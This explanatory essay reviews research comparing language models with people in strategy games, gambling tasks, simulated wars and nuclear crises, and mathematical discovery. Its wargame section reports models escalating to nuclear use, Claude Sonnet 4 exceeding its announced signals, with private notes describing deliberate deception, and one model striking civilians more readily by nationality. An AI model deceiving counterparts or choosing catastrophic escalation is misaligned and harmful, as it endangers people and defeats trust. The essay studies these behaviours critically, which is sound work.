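Nobody can gain an advantage at rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays at random, but a skilled player can beat a predictable opponent by finding the pattern. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and language models play against 15 simple programs. It uses records of 411 people playing 300-round games against these programs, and 90,000 choices from each of four 2025 models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the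 open model GPT OSS 120B) playing the same programs.

GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models won more often than people against the programs with fixed habits. They found the patterns sooner, though people eventually reached a similar win rate. GPT OSS 120B played worse as its games went on. Neither people nor models could exploit the most complicated of these programs.

To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve instead of a formula designed for people. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a computer program to improve its score. Each program predicted a player's next move and was scored on accuracy and simplicity. The team ran the procedure separately for people and for each model, then compared the simplest programs that predicted almost as well as the best ones.

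All of these programs had the same two parts. One learned which of the player's own moves had worked, and the other forecast the opponent's next move. The programs differed mainly in how they made the forecast. The human program counted how often the opponent had played each of the three moves. The Gemini programs counted how often each move had followed each of the three moves, which takes nine counts, and the program for GPT-5.1 used 27 counts.

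Suppose an opponent nearly always plays rock, then paper, then scissors, and starts again. The three simple counts would be equal, so they wouldn't help predict the next move, but the table of nine would show the pattern within a few rounds. The human program could still find the pattern by learning which replies won, but that would probably take longer, which fits how people caught up with the models.

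This is the best evidence from these games of a structural difference, because the programs could take almost any form. The models' own programs also predicted the models' moves better than the program for people did, and the program for people was better at predicting people's moves. But a bigger table mostly adds memory to the same method. The models apparently had the whole game so far in their input, while people had to remember it. Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses about how players choose, and expect expert human players to keep track of more than the average person does.

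*Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025), an earlier study, found a mistake that looks less human. A player built on GPT-4o had much the same trouble with complicated patterns as people do, but it also struggled against a program that simply copied its opponent's last move. The same player built on Llama 3 handled this program well, so the weakness belonged to GPT-4o and not to language models in general.

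### Learning from wins and losses

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*. They gave three standard psychological tasks to 360 people (120 per task) and five models: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Developers have since replaced all five models. The tasks have no opponent, so they test decisions under uncertainty, not reasoning about other players.

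In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player chooses among four decks of cards for 80 rounds. Two decks pay more at first but are worse in the long run because of large penalties. All five models learned to avoid these decks better than people did. Their average scores beat the human average by very large margins, from 1.1 standard deviations for GPT-4o to 2.5 for DeepSeek-R1.

Li and colleagues then fitted a formula from human psychology. After each round, the expected value E of a deck changes according to

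new E = A · old E + u

where u is the felt value of the result if the player chose that deck, and 0 otherwise. A gain of x points has a felt value of x to the power α. The number A determines how much of the past a player keeps. It averaged 0.71 for people and 0.98 for DeepSeek-R1, so after ten rounds a result retains about 3% of its weight for a typical person and 80% for the model. The average value of α was 0.32 for people and 0.84 for DeepSeek-R1. A prize ten times as large therefore feels about twice as good to the person, and counts for about seven times as much to the model.

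These differences are large, but they are in the parameters of a formula for human behavior. The experiment's design probably produced some of them, because the models received a written list of every earlier choice and result, while people saw the latest result and their running total. A person with the same list might well have a higher A.

The second task, the Cambridge Gambling Task, shows a clearer contrast. A coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. The player sees how many there are of each colour, guesses the colour of the box with the coin, and bets between 5% and 95% of their points. People bet cautiously when the split was 6 to 4 and much more when it was 9 to 1. The models changed their bets far less, and o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% whatever the odds.

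These models were near-optimal in the sense that always betting 95% on the more common colour gives the highest average score. But when the colours are split 6 to 4, that bet loses four times in ten, and each loss takes nearly everything the player has in that phase of the game. Someone who had to bear those losses would have good reason to prefer the human pattern.

In the third task, players sort cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. Four of the five models did better than people, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as people. People made more random errors than errors from sticking to the old rule, while the four better models more often erred by sticking to the old rule. Even a perfect player has to make one such error to discover that the rule has changed, so a player who makes few random errors will show the same pattern as these models without being stubborn.

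### The prisoner's dilemma

In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Huang and colleagues used, two players each play a card marked Push or Pull. If both play Push, each earns $400, and if both play Pull, each earns $300. If they differ, the one who played Pull earns $700 and the other gets nothing. Pull pays more whatever the other player does, yet both earn more if both play Push than if both play Pull. When the same two players meet repeatedly, cooperating can earn a player more, because each can punish the other later.

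In 2025, Payne and Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 decisions by language models in the repeated game and found a distinct style for each developer's models. A stable style can still fall within the human range, since people also differ in how readily they cooperate, retaliate and forgive. The finding is therefore better evidence that models differ from one another than that they reason by a non-human process. Developers have since replaced the models in the study.

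Results from Huang and colleagues suggest that newer models still differ by developer. They compared how often people and models opened a five-round game with each of two cards. All three Claude models differed from people by exactly 57 percentage points, and GPT-5.6 Sol by exactly 43. Since these figures add up to 100, the most likely explanation is that people split 57 to 43 between the cards, while Claude always chose one and GPT-5.6 Sol the other.

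Either choice would be ordinary in a single person, but it would be unusual for everyone in a population to make the same one. A company that consults many copies of one model is dealing with something like that population. Models from the same developer do not always play alike, however. Gemini 3.1 Flash differed from people by 54 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro by only 15.

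## How language models behave in simulated wars and nuclear crises

In a wargame, players take the roles of leaders or commanders in an invented conflict and decide what to do as it unfolds. Governments use these games to study decisions that are too dangerous to test in real life. Since 2024, researchers have had language models play them, and in several studies the models escalated, sometimes as far as nuclear war. Most of these studies had no human players, so it is hard to tell whether the models behaved differently from people or just responded to the game's incentives.

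### Experts and models in the same crisis

One early study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), did include people. It gave the same crisis separately to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all long since replaced. Both the experts and the models had to advise the US president on a confrontation near Taiwan between an American aircraft carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels. They first set rules for opening fire and for using a new AI-controlled weapon. Then they learned that the weapon had misfired and caused casualties among the militia, and they chose a response.

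Each model simulated whole teams by writing a discussion among six invented players and then listing the team's decisions. The game offered 21 possible actions over the two moves. For 16 of them, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose the action. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. This does not show that the rates were equal. The version that Lamparth and colleagues published in conference proceedings had only 107 experts in 21 teams, and its figures were 13 for GPT-3.5 and 8 for GPT-4.

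The models were more restrained than the experts in some choices and more aggressive in others. All three were more likely to order the ships to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the new weapon choose targets, and on the second move all three models favoured a surge in arms production. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the models "can be more aggressive" than people, though some later papers omit the "can".

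The simulated players differed from the experts more in their discussions than in their decisions. The experts argued with one another, while the simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when instructed to. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change what the team did. The more discussion a model wrote, the more aggressive its choices became, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts but made GPT-4o more aggressive than them.

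The president's orders put the lives of American service members first, then the safety of the ships, then avoiding escalation. Oddly, adding these orders to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not fire more often, but they ordered their forces to hold fire less often.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had each of five models control eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

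### A tournament of nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the best-known study of this kind. It tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which their developers have since replaced. In each game, two players led invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

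On every turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next action. It then chose a public signal of what it intended to do and an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides acted at the same time, so neither could see the other's action before choosing its own.

The models chose each action from a ladder of 30 options, seeing only descriptions and not the value assigned to each option. Complete surrender was −95 and a return to the positions before the crisis was 0. All-out conventional war was 100, a first strike with a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon was 450, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities was 1,000. On each turn, the side whose action had the higher value gained territory in proportion to the difference. A side that got 5 points ahead won at once, and otherwise the side with more territory won when time ran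 out.

Payne recorded signals separately from actions, so the study could measure bluffing. GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. Claude was reliable when its actions were mild, but 70% of its actions between 200 and 500 on the escalation ladder went further than it had announced. Payne regards this as a cunning strategy of building trust and then exploiting it, but some of the pattern would appear without any such strategy. If a player's signals and actions sometimes differ for any reason, its most extreme actions will tend to be ones that exceeded its signals. The models' private notes do describe deliberate deception, but the reasoning in those notes may not be what produced the actions.

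Nuclear threats seldom worked. After one side took a nuclear-level action (125 or more on the escalation ladder), the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The table shows how far up the ladder each model went. Each model filled 14 seats, including both seats in the game against itself. The numbers in brackets are counts of seats.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | Tactical use (450 or more) | Strategic threat (850 or more) | Strategic war (1,000) |
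|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% (14) | 86% (12) | 64% (9) | 0% (0) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% (14) | 79% (11) | 29% (4) | 7% (1) |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% (13) | 64% (9) | 36% (5) | 14% (2) |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, although it appears to be the model most willing to start one. To imitate the confusion of real crises, Payne added accidents to the game. Whenever a model took a nuclear action, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an option one to three steps higher, and the opponent could not tell that the change was accidental. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning before a strategic strike (950) in one game and several tactical strikes (725) in another, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war, on turn 4 of a game in which the briefing described an enemy first strike as imminent.

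The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* counts 46 accidents in the study's 21 games and notes that accidents could only make an action more severe. The table includes the results of these accidents, so some of the other crossings may also have been accidental.

### What the figure of 95% refers to

Much of the public reaction to the study centred on a claim that the models used nuclear weapons 95% of the time. Payne uses that figure both for games in which both sides made nuclear signals and for games in which at least one side crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use. Each figure means 20 of the 21 games. In the one game without tactical use, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

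Panda and Reddie (2026) give a third version of the figure in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, where 95% is the share of games in which at least one side made nuclear signals. In Payne's results, at least one side did so in every game.

Even the figure for tactical use needs care, because it seems to count every action valued at 450 or more, including two that are threats to destroy cities (850 and 950) rather than strikes. It also counts games rather than decisions, so a game with 30 turns of diplomacy and one nuclear strike counts the same as a game with a strike on every turn. According to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, no model took actions at or above the tactical threshold more than 11% of the time.

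### How deadlines reversed the results

Nine of the games had no deadline in their briefing and could last up to 40 turns. The other 12 had to end within 12 to 20 turns. Without a deadline, Claude won all six of its games against the other models, and GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games. With a deadline, Claude won two and lost four, while GPT-5.2 won six and lost two.

GPT-5.2 won more because it escalated more. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in one of the six seats it played without a deadline and in all eight it played with one. In one game, whichever side held more territory after turn 15 would get all the disputed mining rights. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, wrote that it had no future turn in which to recover, used a tactical nuclear weapon, and won. Its opponents often failed to foresee such attacks because, until then, it had threatened more than it carried out.

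Payne argues that training gave GPT-5.2 a strong preference for restraint, which gave way once the alternative was certain defeat. This would matter for safety testing, because a model that looked harmless in a long game could be dangerous in a short one. But the games with deadlines also had more alarming briefings. Players in one scenario read that success required decisive nuclear action, and players in another read that "all options must be considered" because defeat would end the nation's independence. The briefings for games without deadlines contained nothing comparable, so the deadline may not have caused the whole change. The contest over mining rights is the clearest evidence that the deadline had some effect, because its briefing did not mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 played that scenario against both rivals, crossed the tactical threshold each time, and won both games.

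### The concessions that no model made

Eight of the 30 options were conciliatory, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. No model chose any of them during the tournament, though models sometimes moved from a severe action to a less severe one. The mildest action any model took, which made up 6.9% of choices, was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions.

Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", but the rules make it less puzzling. A side that conceded while its opponent pressed forward lost territory, and a side that lost enough territory lost the game. The scoring did not reward keeping the peace, and several briefings included warnings that backing down would lead to disaster. A person might still have tried a small concession to see whether the opponent would make one too.

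The study had no human control group, so it can't show whether people would have done the same. Payne compares the models with history, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But the players in this game had to think about a score rather than the millions of deaths that real leaders had to consider. People may also use nuclear weapons freely when they know that nobody will die.

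### Three explanations

Payne himself attributes the models' behaviour to a psychology of their own. He argues that training gives each model particular preferences, and that none of them feels the fear that helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Claude escalated steadily but always stopped short of strategic war, Gemini was erratic, and GPT-5.2 held back until a deadline approached. Payne sees parallels with how earlier models from the same companies played the prisoner's dilemma. If he is right, each model should keep a recognisable style when the rules and the story change, and people playing the same game should behave differently from the models.

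Panda and Reddie think the models may be repeating what people have written. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve. Governments also publicly exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing them, and officials usually keep their doubts private. People have written much less about how to accept defeat or stop a nuclear war after the first strike. A model that learned from this record would escalate by imitating people, but it would be imitating what they say in public rather than what they do in a crisis. If this explanation is right, models from different companies should share the tendency, since they learn from much the same text, and more writing about restraint in the training data should weaken it.

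The models might also escalate because the game rewards it. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a crisis between two nuclear powers with a border dispute and let the models playing them set their own goals. The crisis ended without war, and did so again when one side had new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. If this objective caused the escalation, escalation should mostly disappear without it, and people with the same objective should escalate too.

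League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say their results can't settle the question. Their game also differed from Payne's by letting the models write any move they liked instead of choosing from a menu.

### Evidence from newer tests

GPT-5.2 has also taken part in tests with very different rules, so its behavior can be compared across settings. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country in the last round of a game against an opponent without nuclear weapons. The instructions said that the country's leaders expected to win, and a nuclear strike guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used 76 crisis scenarios with no score or winner, and asked eight models to recommend one of five responses, ranging from no escalation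 to nuclear use.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Use of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | Win against an opponent that can't retaliate | 100% of runs in English |
| Payne, with a deadline | Hold more territory when time runs out | Crossed the threshold in 8 of 8 seats |
| Payne, no deadline | Gain territory over as many as 40 turns | Crossed the threshold in 1 of 6 seats |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend a response to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |

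The rows aren't directly comparable, because a model has many chances to use a nuclear weapon in a whole game but only one in a single question. The crises also varied in severity. Still, the difference is too large for GPT-5.2 to have the same tendency to use nuclear weapons in every situation. How much a model escalates seems to depend heavily on whether it has to win and whether escalation is the way to win. In the benchmark, models recommended threatening nuclear force much more often than using it, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

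Models behave differently under the same rules, so the rules alone don't explain their choices. In one of Touchent's scenarios, the country was already winning easily and had no need to strike. GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 English runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40% of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. Jensen and colleagues found statistically significant differences in escalation between 27 of the 28 pairs of models.

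These differences are real, but "psychology" may be too strong a word for them. In the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use, yet it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. A person that cautious about nuclear weapons would probably be more willing to cooperate on arms control. The models were also inconsistent when Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% of them it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. With that much variation, six games between each pair of models are too few to separate a model's style from chance.

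The most suggestive evidence that human writing influences the models comes from changing the language they reason in. Touchent kept the prompt in English but told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason in Japanese. In the scenario where the strike was unnecessary, it launched in 37% of runs, compared with 93% when told to reason in English. When reasoning in Japanese, it often brought up civilians or morality, though neither was in the prompt. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells on the victims, so reasoning in Japanese leads the model towards different associations. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this against the training data. Language made little difference to five of the other models, which launched in most runs whatever language they used.

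Models may also treat countries differently because of what people have written about them. When Jensen and colleagues put different states in the same scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% of the time for the United States. This could reflect the states' actual policies. In a small sample of answers that the researchers read closely, a quarter of those for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The results of an informal test of late-2026 models are harder to explain by policy. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own side's civilians, when the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in 27 of 32 runs when the other side's civilians were Iranian and in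 none of 32 when they were American. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern.

Together, the tests suggest that the objective largely determines whether escalation is attractive, and that training affects which models then escalate. Human writing plausibly plays a part too, but its effect is much harder to isolate because every model's preferences come partly from text.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

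One experiment could test all three explanations by changing one thing at a time in Payne's game. One version would remove the instruction to win and the territory score. In another, researchers would train one copy of an open-weight model on accounts of crises that ended in compromise, and a second copy on the same amount of unrelated text. In a third, national security experts would play by the original rules.

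| Change | If models have their own psychology | If they copy the written record | If the game rewards escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has to win | Each model keeps its style | Escalation falls a little | Escalation mostly disappears |
| A copy trains on accounts of compromise | Little change | Escalation falls | Little change while escalation still wins |
| Experts play the same game | They behave unlike any of the models | They make more concessions | They escalate about as much as the models |

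The results could well be mixed, so the experiment would need enough games to estimate how much each factor contributes. It would also have to keep the available actions the same throughout and leave out the accidents. The human players matter most for deciding whether the escalation is non-human. If experts also refused every concession and used nuclear weapons in nearly every game, the study's results would reflect the game more than the models.

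### Whether simple instructions reduce escalation

Users may be able to reduce escalation without knowing its cause. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) used a small model, Mistral-7B, to rerun one scenario from Rivera and colleagues' eight-country game. They scored each action on a scale from −2, for steps such as opening peace talks, to 60, for nuclear escalation, and ran ten simulations for each change they tried.

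Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable next word. Lowering it from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%, from 6.37 to 3.33. At the original temperature, adding a short summary of research on escalation to the instructions lowered the score by only 8%. Asking the model to write privately about balancing its objectives against the risk of provoking others lowered it by 28%, and asking it to write about ways to de-escalate lowered it by 57%. With that last instruction, the model took no nuclear actions in any simulation.

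The interventions reduced escalation in this game but did not eliminate it. By the last simulated day, the average score was 6.5 with the best instruction, compared with 11.1 without it. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. A country could get a low score by finding a clever settlement or by letting its neighbours do as they liked.

The two methods probably work for different reasons. A low temperature makes unlikely choices rarer, so it should help when a model escalates only occasionally. In the benchmark, 78% of the nuclear answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek came on questions where it gave a non-nuclear answer in other runs, and a lower temperature might well remove many of those. It would not change GPT-5.2's behavior in Touchent's game, where the model chose to launch every time.

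Telling the model to write about de-escalation changes what it considers before it acts, and the topic appears to matter more than the act of reflecting. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write out all its analysis in English, without saying what to think about, the launch rate in the unnecessary-strike scenario rose from 40% to 93%.

Elbaum and Panter chose Mistral-7B as a hard test, expecting a small model with little safety training to escalate readily. Reducing escalation in that model does not guarantee success with others, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication with newer ones. Researchers have replicated the escalation itself more thoroughly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a study by Xu and colleagues that found similar escalation in 12 models newer than those Rivera and colleagues had used.

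In the closest test on later models, Jensen and colleagues pushed toward escalation instead, telling the models that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. Nuclear recommendations rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model GLM, while the other five models showed no significant change. An instruction that makes one model less likely to escalate may therefore have little effect on another, and anyone relying on such an instruction would need to test it on the model they use.

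## When a machine's solution is new

Unlike an invented nuclear crisis, a mathematical problem has a right answer against which to check a model's work. This makes mathematics a better place to find out whether machines have new ideas or merely unusual ones. But people use "new" in several senses, and a result can be new in only some of them.

### New to whom, and in what way

*Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) distinguishes ideas that are new to whoever produces them from ideas that nobody has had before. The standard chess openings that AlphaZero found for itself were new only to AlphaZero, while some of AlphaGo Zero's corner variations were new to everyone.

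A claim that an idea is new is only as reliable as the search for earlier examples. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had only found solutions already in print, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Even the weaker kind of novelty is uncertain with language models, because a model may have read the answer during training. For a challenge called First Proof in February 2026, mathematicians therefore chose ten research questions that were unlikely to be in any training data. Models solved more than half of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Such a test would be harder to run for strategy, because war plans are secret and companies seldom publish the plans they rejected.

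Boden also describes three ways of arriving at a new idea. Combination joins familiar ideas that people had not joined before, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploration finds new ideas within the rules of an accepted way of thinking, such as an untried chess opening. Transformation changes one of the rules. Friedrich von Kekulé dropped the rule that every organic molecule is a string of carbon atoms when he proposed that benzene is a ring, which opened up a new area of chemistry. Boden admits that the line between exploration and transformation is blurred, because even a trivial change of rule makes something possible that wasn't possible before.

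Boden defines a creative idea as one that is new and valuable, and elsewhere adds that it must be surprising. When judging machines, it helps to consider these three criteria separately. The product of two random 40-digit numbers is almost certainly new to history, but it is neither surprising nor valuable. A beginner who gives away a queen surprises grandmasters, but the move is neither new nor good. The solutions GPT-5 found were useful to anyone who had missed them, but they were not new.

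### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs of n points on a flat page can be exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement was a square grid, shrunk so that a well-chosen distance becomes the unit. In a grid with spacing 1, each point has 4 neighbours at distance 1. It has 16 at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and each sum gives 8 neighbours. If we shrink the grid until √65 becomes 1, a very large grid has almost 8n unit pairs instead of almost 2n.

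65 works well because it is 5 × 13. Each new prime factor that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number of neighbours, so multiplying by 17 gives 1,105 and 32 neighbours. But the distance also grows, so the grid has to be larger before most points have all their neighbours. The best compromise gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. As n grows, the exponent falls towards 1, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could avoid this.

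In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. It constructed arrangements of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above 0. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014 (OpenAI, 2026). At that rate, the number of pairs per point rises by about 1% every time the number of points doubles.

Sawin was one of nine mathematicians who published a shorter version of the proof with their reactions to it, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. In outline, it runs:

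1. Treat each grid point as a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. In this system 5 is no longer prime, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i). Choosing one factor or the other for each such prime produces the extra neighbours.
2. Replace this system with a larger one of the same general kind, called a number field. Each field has a degree, which is 2 for Erdős's grid. In suitable fields a single ordinary prime, such as 101, splits into more factors as the degree rises, so there are more choices to make.
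3. Keep the prime and the size of the region fixed, and move through an endless series of fields of rising degree. The points form a grid in many dimensions, which the proof then projects onto the page.
4. In a field of degree 2f, there are at most B^f points and about A^f unit pairs or more, where A and B are constants and A is larger. The exponent is then at least log A / log B, which stays above 1 however large f becomes.

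In most series of fields, the arithmetic becomes harder to control as the degree rises, which would cancel the gain. A theorem that Golod and Shafarevich proved in the 1960s supplies a series, called a class field tower, in which this doesn't happen. In the worked example by Alon and colleagues, δ is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed δ above 0 refutes the conjecture.

Almost every part of this existed already. Number theorists had built such towers with infinitely many primes that split in the right way, and others had used towers to design codes and pack spheres. The method for finding enough points at distance 1 resembles one that Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used for a different purpose. The new step was to let the degree rise in a problem about points in the plane. The model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system, whereas Erdős had fixed the number system and brought in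 more primes.

Sawin explains why experts would have missed this. The natural way to generalise the grid is to pick one larger number field and take bigger and bigger regions of it. This gives exactly Erdős's bound whichever field one picks, so nothing suggests that a series of fields would do better. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree. He had thought of letting the degree rise, but found it "very scary" because such calculations are hard to control and often fail. Thomas Bloom adds that few people were looking for a counterexample, since Erdős had always believed the conjecture.

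In Boden's terms, this was mostly combination, and it was new to history. Experts disagree about how original it was. Arul Shankar credits the model with original and ingenious ideas, while Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the right group of specialists would have found the counterexample in a similar time if asked to look for one. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*) that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new.

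Timothy Gowers proposes making such disagreements more precise by measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. The hint "Look for a counterexample" carries one bit if a proof and a disproof are equally likely. If the expert gave the conjecture only a 5% chance of being false, it would carry log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, by the same formula that measures the surprise of a move. A later hint would be to try fields of rising degree. Gowers guesses that the whole series is fairly short, and much shorter than for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof that nearly settled a related Erdős problem. He calls this wild speculation, and Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a finished proof obvious.

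The result had value beyond the problem itself. Within days, according to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians had used related techniques to solve other important problems.

### The Jacobian conjecture

Some rules for turning three numbers into three others are reversible, meaning that the output always determines the input. For rules made of polynomials, a quantity called the Jacobian determinant shows whether this is true near each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, two different inputs that are close enough together never give the same output. The Jacobian conjecture held that two different inputs then never give the same output, however far apart they are.

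The Jacobian conjecture is false. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in July 2026, crediting Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work that led to the answer. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check those three outputs in a few minutes using only fraction arithmetic.

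Finding the rule was much harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, Terence Tao calculates that 1,299 coefficients of the determinant must all be zero. The rule uses three polynomials, each with only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore considers it highly unlikely that anyone would find the rule by brute force.

Mathematicians later worked out why the example exists. A cubic polynomial that is the product of three different linear ones, L₁L₂L₃, can be written as a linear polynomial times a quadratic one in three ways, because any of the three factors can stand alone. Multiplication therefore sends three different pairs to the same cubic. But if the linear polynomial shares no root with the quadratic, a small change can't mix up which root belongs to which, so the product does determine the factors close to any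 one pair. The conjecture ruled out this combination. The remaining step is to show that a suitable set of these pairs can be relabelled as ordinary three-dimensional space, and Tao has no completely satisfying geometric explanation of why that works.

Multiplying polynomials is school algebra, and the test for a shared root is a standard tool. The rule itself was new, although mathematicians had searched the same space of possible rules for decades. Finding it was exploration in Boden's sense. The geometric account came later, so it doesn't tell us how the model found the rule.

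### The Unique Games Conjecture

People had not neglected the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns a large set of equations, each of which fixes the difference between two unknowns, counted around a clock face with p hours. Some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations. According to the conjecture, finding values that satisfy even 1% is NP-hard when p is large enough, which means that a fast method for finding them would also give fast solutions to thousands of problems that researchers believe have none. If the conjecture is true, it shows how close any fast method can get to the best answer for a large family of problems.

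Some researchers had expected the Unique Games Conjecture to be disproved. By 2018, four papers had brought specialists about halfway to a proof, as *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) describes. OpenAI released a complete AI-generated proof in October 2026, with a version that a computer can check.

Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, spent weeks studying this proof with Khot and others. Proofs of this type rely on a code, which writes out an answer at such length that checking a few symbols will probably expose any inconsistency. Earlier attempts used two existing codes, the Long Code and the Hadamard Code, and got stuck on their limitations. Moshkovitz regards a new tree-based code as the innovation, according to talk announcements that her husband, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026), posted in *More podcasts, conversations,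 talks*. He had reported in an earlier post, *The Mathocalypse*, that she considered the construction completely new.

She calls the code "Hadamard with a noise test", which suggests that it is related to known codes, and the general structure of the proof was also familiar. But specialists had known for years which part was missing and had not managed to build it, so Bloom's explanation for the unit distance result, that hardly anyone had looked in the right direction, doesn't apply here. The new code probably belongs somewhere between exploration and transformation.

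### Is it only recombination?

A common sceptical argument says that language models can't produce anything really new. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. A language model learns everything it knows from human work.
2. Whatever it produces is therefore a recombination of human ideas.
3. A recombination of existing ideas is not really new.
4. So nothing a language model produces is really new.

Step 1 is no longer accurate, because models now also learn from their own successes on tasks with checkable answers.

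Step 2 could mean only that a model's output consists of known symbols and rules of inference. That is true, but it is equally true of Kekulé, who also learned chemistry from other people. Step 2 could also mean that a model can only join ideas that are already close in the literature. The unit distance proof is evidence against this reading. Number theorists knew about class field towers, and geometers knew about the grid, but nobody had connected the two in this way.

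Step 3 conflicts with how we judge people. Boden classes Shakespeare's image of sleep mending a torn sleeve as combination, and most historically new work by professional scientists as exploration. If only transformation counted as new, most good scientists would never have had a new idea.

A more careful sceptic would argue from what models have done so far, without claiming that novelty is impossible for them. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (Schneier on Security, August 2026) classed nearly all of AI's mathematical advances as either counterexamples or new applications of known techniques. It described models as strong at searching and recombining, but said they had not developed any substantial new theory and that "true novelty" was still largely beyond them. The essay predicted that this would change, probably sooner rather than later.

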